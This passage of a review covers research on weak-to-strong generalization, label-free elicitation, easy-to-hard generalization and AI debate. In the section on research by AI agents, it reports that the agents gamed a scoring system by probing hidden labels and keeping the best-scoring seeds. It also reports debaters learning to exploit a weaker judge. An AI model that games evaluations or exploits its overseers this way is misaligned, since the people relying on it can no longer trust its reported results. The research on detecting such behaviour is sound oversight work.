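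The student can also help by filtering out bad labels. *SwS* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a student on new mathematics problems of the kinds it often fails. In one experiment, a generally weaker model supplied the answer keys, and the student still improved further. The method discards problems on which the student never matches the key. This removes most wrong keys, because the student rarely makes the same mistake as the weaker model. The filter would miss a wrong key that matched one of the student's own common mistakes, which is the kind Zhu and Kang found so harmful.

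### Why people may be harder to learn from than small models

A small model's errors are partly haphazard, and larger students were worse at copying them than smaller students were. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy. Language models learn from human writing, so they can predict what people believe, including their false beliefs. It might be easy for a capable student to learn to give the rater's answer instead of the true one, and both would earn the same reward.

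One experiment tested an extreme case by adding a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" to every question, with the supervisor's verdict filled in, so that copying the supervisor took no skill. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. Real human errors probably lie somewhere between this case and a small model's errors, but nobody has established where.

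Their second caveat is that the students may have already seen people do these tasks well. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the internet, so a student could have learned the answers in pretraining. No such examples would exist for a task beyond human ability. To reduce this problem, they ran a test with image models whose pretraining included no category labels. An older model, AlexNet, supervised two stronger ones:

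| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So a student can outperform its supervisor even if it never saw the task's labels during pretraining. The table also shows a weakness of the measure. The second student was more accurate than the first but recovered less of the gap, because its ceiling was higher. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, so the measure can't be used on tasks that lack them.

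Later papers raise further doubts. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that its weak and strong models differ only in size, while future systems may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a student could pick up a supervisor's bad aims as well as its mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, so the supervisor's quality still matters even when the student is capable.

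### Research by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much larger gains from methods that AI agents had invented. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000.

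The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes 0.97 an unreliable estimate. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best on the test. They also recovered hidden labels by changing the prediction for one example and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified hacks like these, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but repeated scoring can inflate results even without deliberate cheating.

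The researchers ran a better test by applying the two best methods to new tasks, where the agents could adjust settings but not redesign the methods. On judging mathematics solutions, the methods recovered 0.94 and 0.75 of the gap. On judging programs, the better one recovered 0.47, about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The other, which relied on the student's guesses before training, made the student worse than its supervisor. Those guesses were much worse for code than for mathematics.

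The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original task. So the method that recovered 0.97 apparently has not been tested in production.

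The method estimates how likely each individual label is to be wrong, which the noise corrections described earlier do not do. It bases this estimate on the supervisor's confidence and the student's own preference, revises the labels accordingly, and trains the student on them. It failed on Sonnet 4 because the untrained model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help. They tried only one way, in which the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately.

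### Eliciting what a model knows without labels

If the student already has the ability, a developer might be able to bring it out without a supervisor. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that the student already has the knowledge. On seven of their language tasks, the largest models did about as well from five correct examples in the prompt as from full training on many tasks.

In another test, they trained students on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a simple formula to the students' internal activity. The formula was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% when they fitted it to models that hadn't been trained on weak labels. Models fully trained on correct labels were right 82% of the time. Training on weak labels, despite their errors, had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from inside the model, even though the model's own answers were less accurate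 than the formula's. Fitting the formula still required correct labels.

*Contrast-consistent search* is meant to work without labels, by using logic. If a model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, it should give B a 20% chance of being better than A. The method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives confident verdicts consistent with this rule. The search doesn't establish which end of the pattern means "better", so one of the agents' methods used the weak supervisor's majority opinion to decide. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the pattern and the supervisor agreed, and recovered 0.93 of the gap. The human researchers had tuned four methods, including one that used no labels, and none recovered more than 0.23.

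The 0.93 result was subject to the same repeated scoring as the agents' other results. It also comes from combining weak labels with elicitation, so it doesn't show that elicitation works alone. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either, since a model that always chooses the longer reply satisfies the consistency rule perfectly.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People can often label easy problems correctly but can't judge hard ones. Developers could train only on the easy problems and rely on the student to generalize to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below various limits, the lowest of which was 800, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty.

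The models improved on average, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before this training, or slightly worse. The ratings measure difficulty for people, though, and some puzzles that people find easy may be hard for a model.

On the language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well, but including harder examples generally raised accuracy further. Every label in this experiment was correct and every training set was the same size, so neither wrong labels nor the amount of data can explain the difference.

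A variation is to train a verifier on easy problems and use it to judge attempts at hard ones. This could work where judging is easier than solving, because the verifier may need to recognise only familiar kinds of mistake. The coding test in the Anthropic study was partly of this kind. Its student learned to judge programs for easy and medium problems, and the test added problems that ranged up to very hard. The 0.47 result combines both groups, so we can't tell from it how well the student judged the hard ones. Step verifiers typically fail on problems harder than those they learned from, which is discouraging.

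### Debate before a weaker judge

The supervisor can also get help. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can follow an objection it could not have found itself, such as that a program fails on a particular input.

Debate most clearly helps when the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't, such as a long document they can quote from. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a harder case, where the judge sees all the evidence. A strong model wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a critic could agree or object. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer. The score is F1 averaged over correct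 and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

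In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false negative rate about the same. For selecting answers, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives.

Elasky and colleagues think debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. In a sample of correct verdicts by the judge gpt-oss-20B, it had checked the answer itself 82% of the time without a critic and 31% with one. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The study can't separate the effects of the two conditions because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together.

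Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In these tests, debate therefore worked much like CriticGPT, which lists possible faults for a human rater, except that a model took the rater's place.

People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With a single adviser that might be arguing for either side, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

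That improvement started from a low base, because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Guessing would have given 50%. The two groups also began ten points apart and finished nine points apart. With about 100 people per experiment on average, a difference of that size could be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant change.

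*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to weak AI judges. On claims about Covid and the climate, a single adviser helped judges a great deal when it argued for the truth and misled them badly when it didn't. Debate gave smaller gains but protected judges from being badly misled, especially the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who can't tell whether an adviser is honest might reasonably prefer debate.

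Most of these studies measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, not whether those verdicts train a better system. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models through debate, using reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and the first replies before the judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe work on this kind of training as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters trained with a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.
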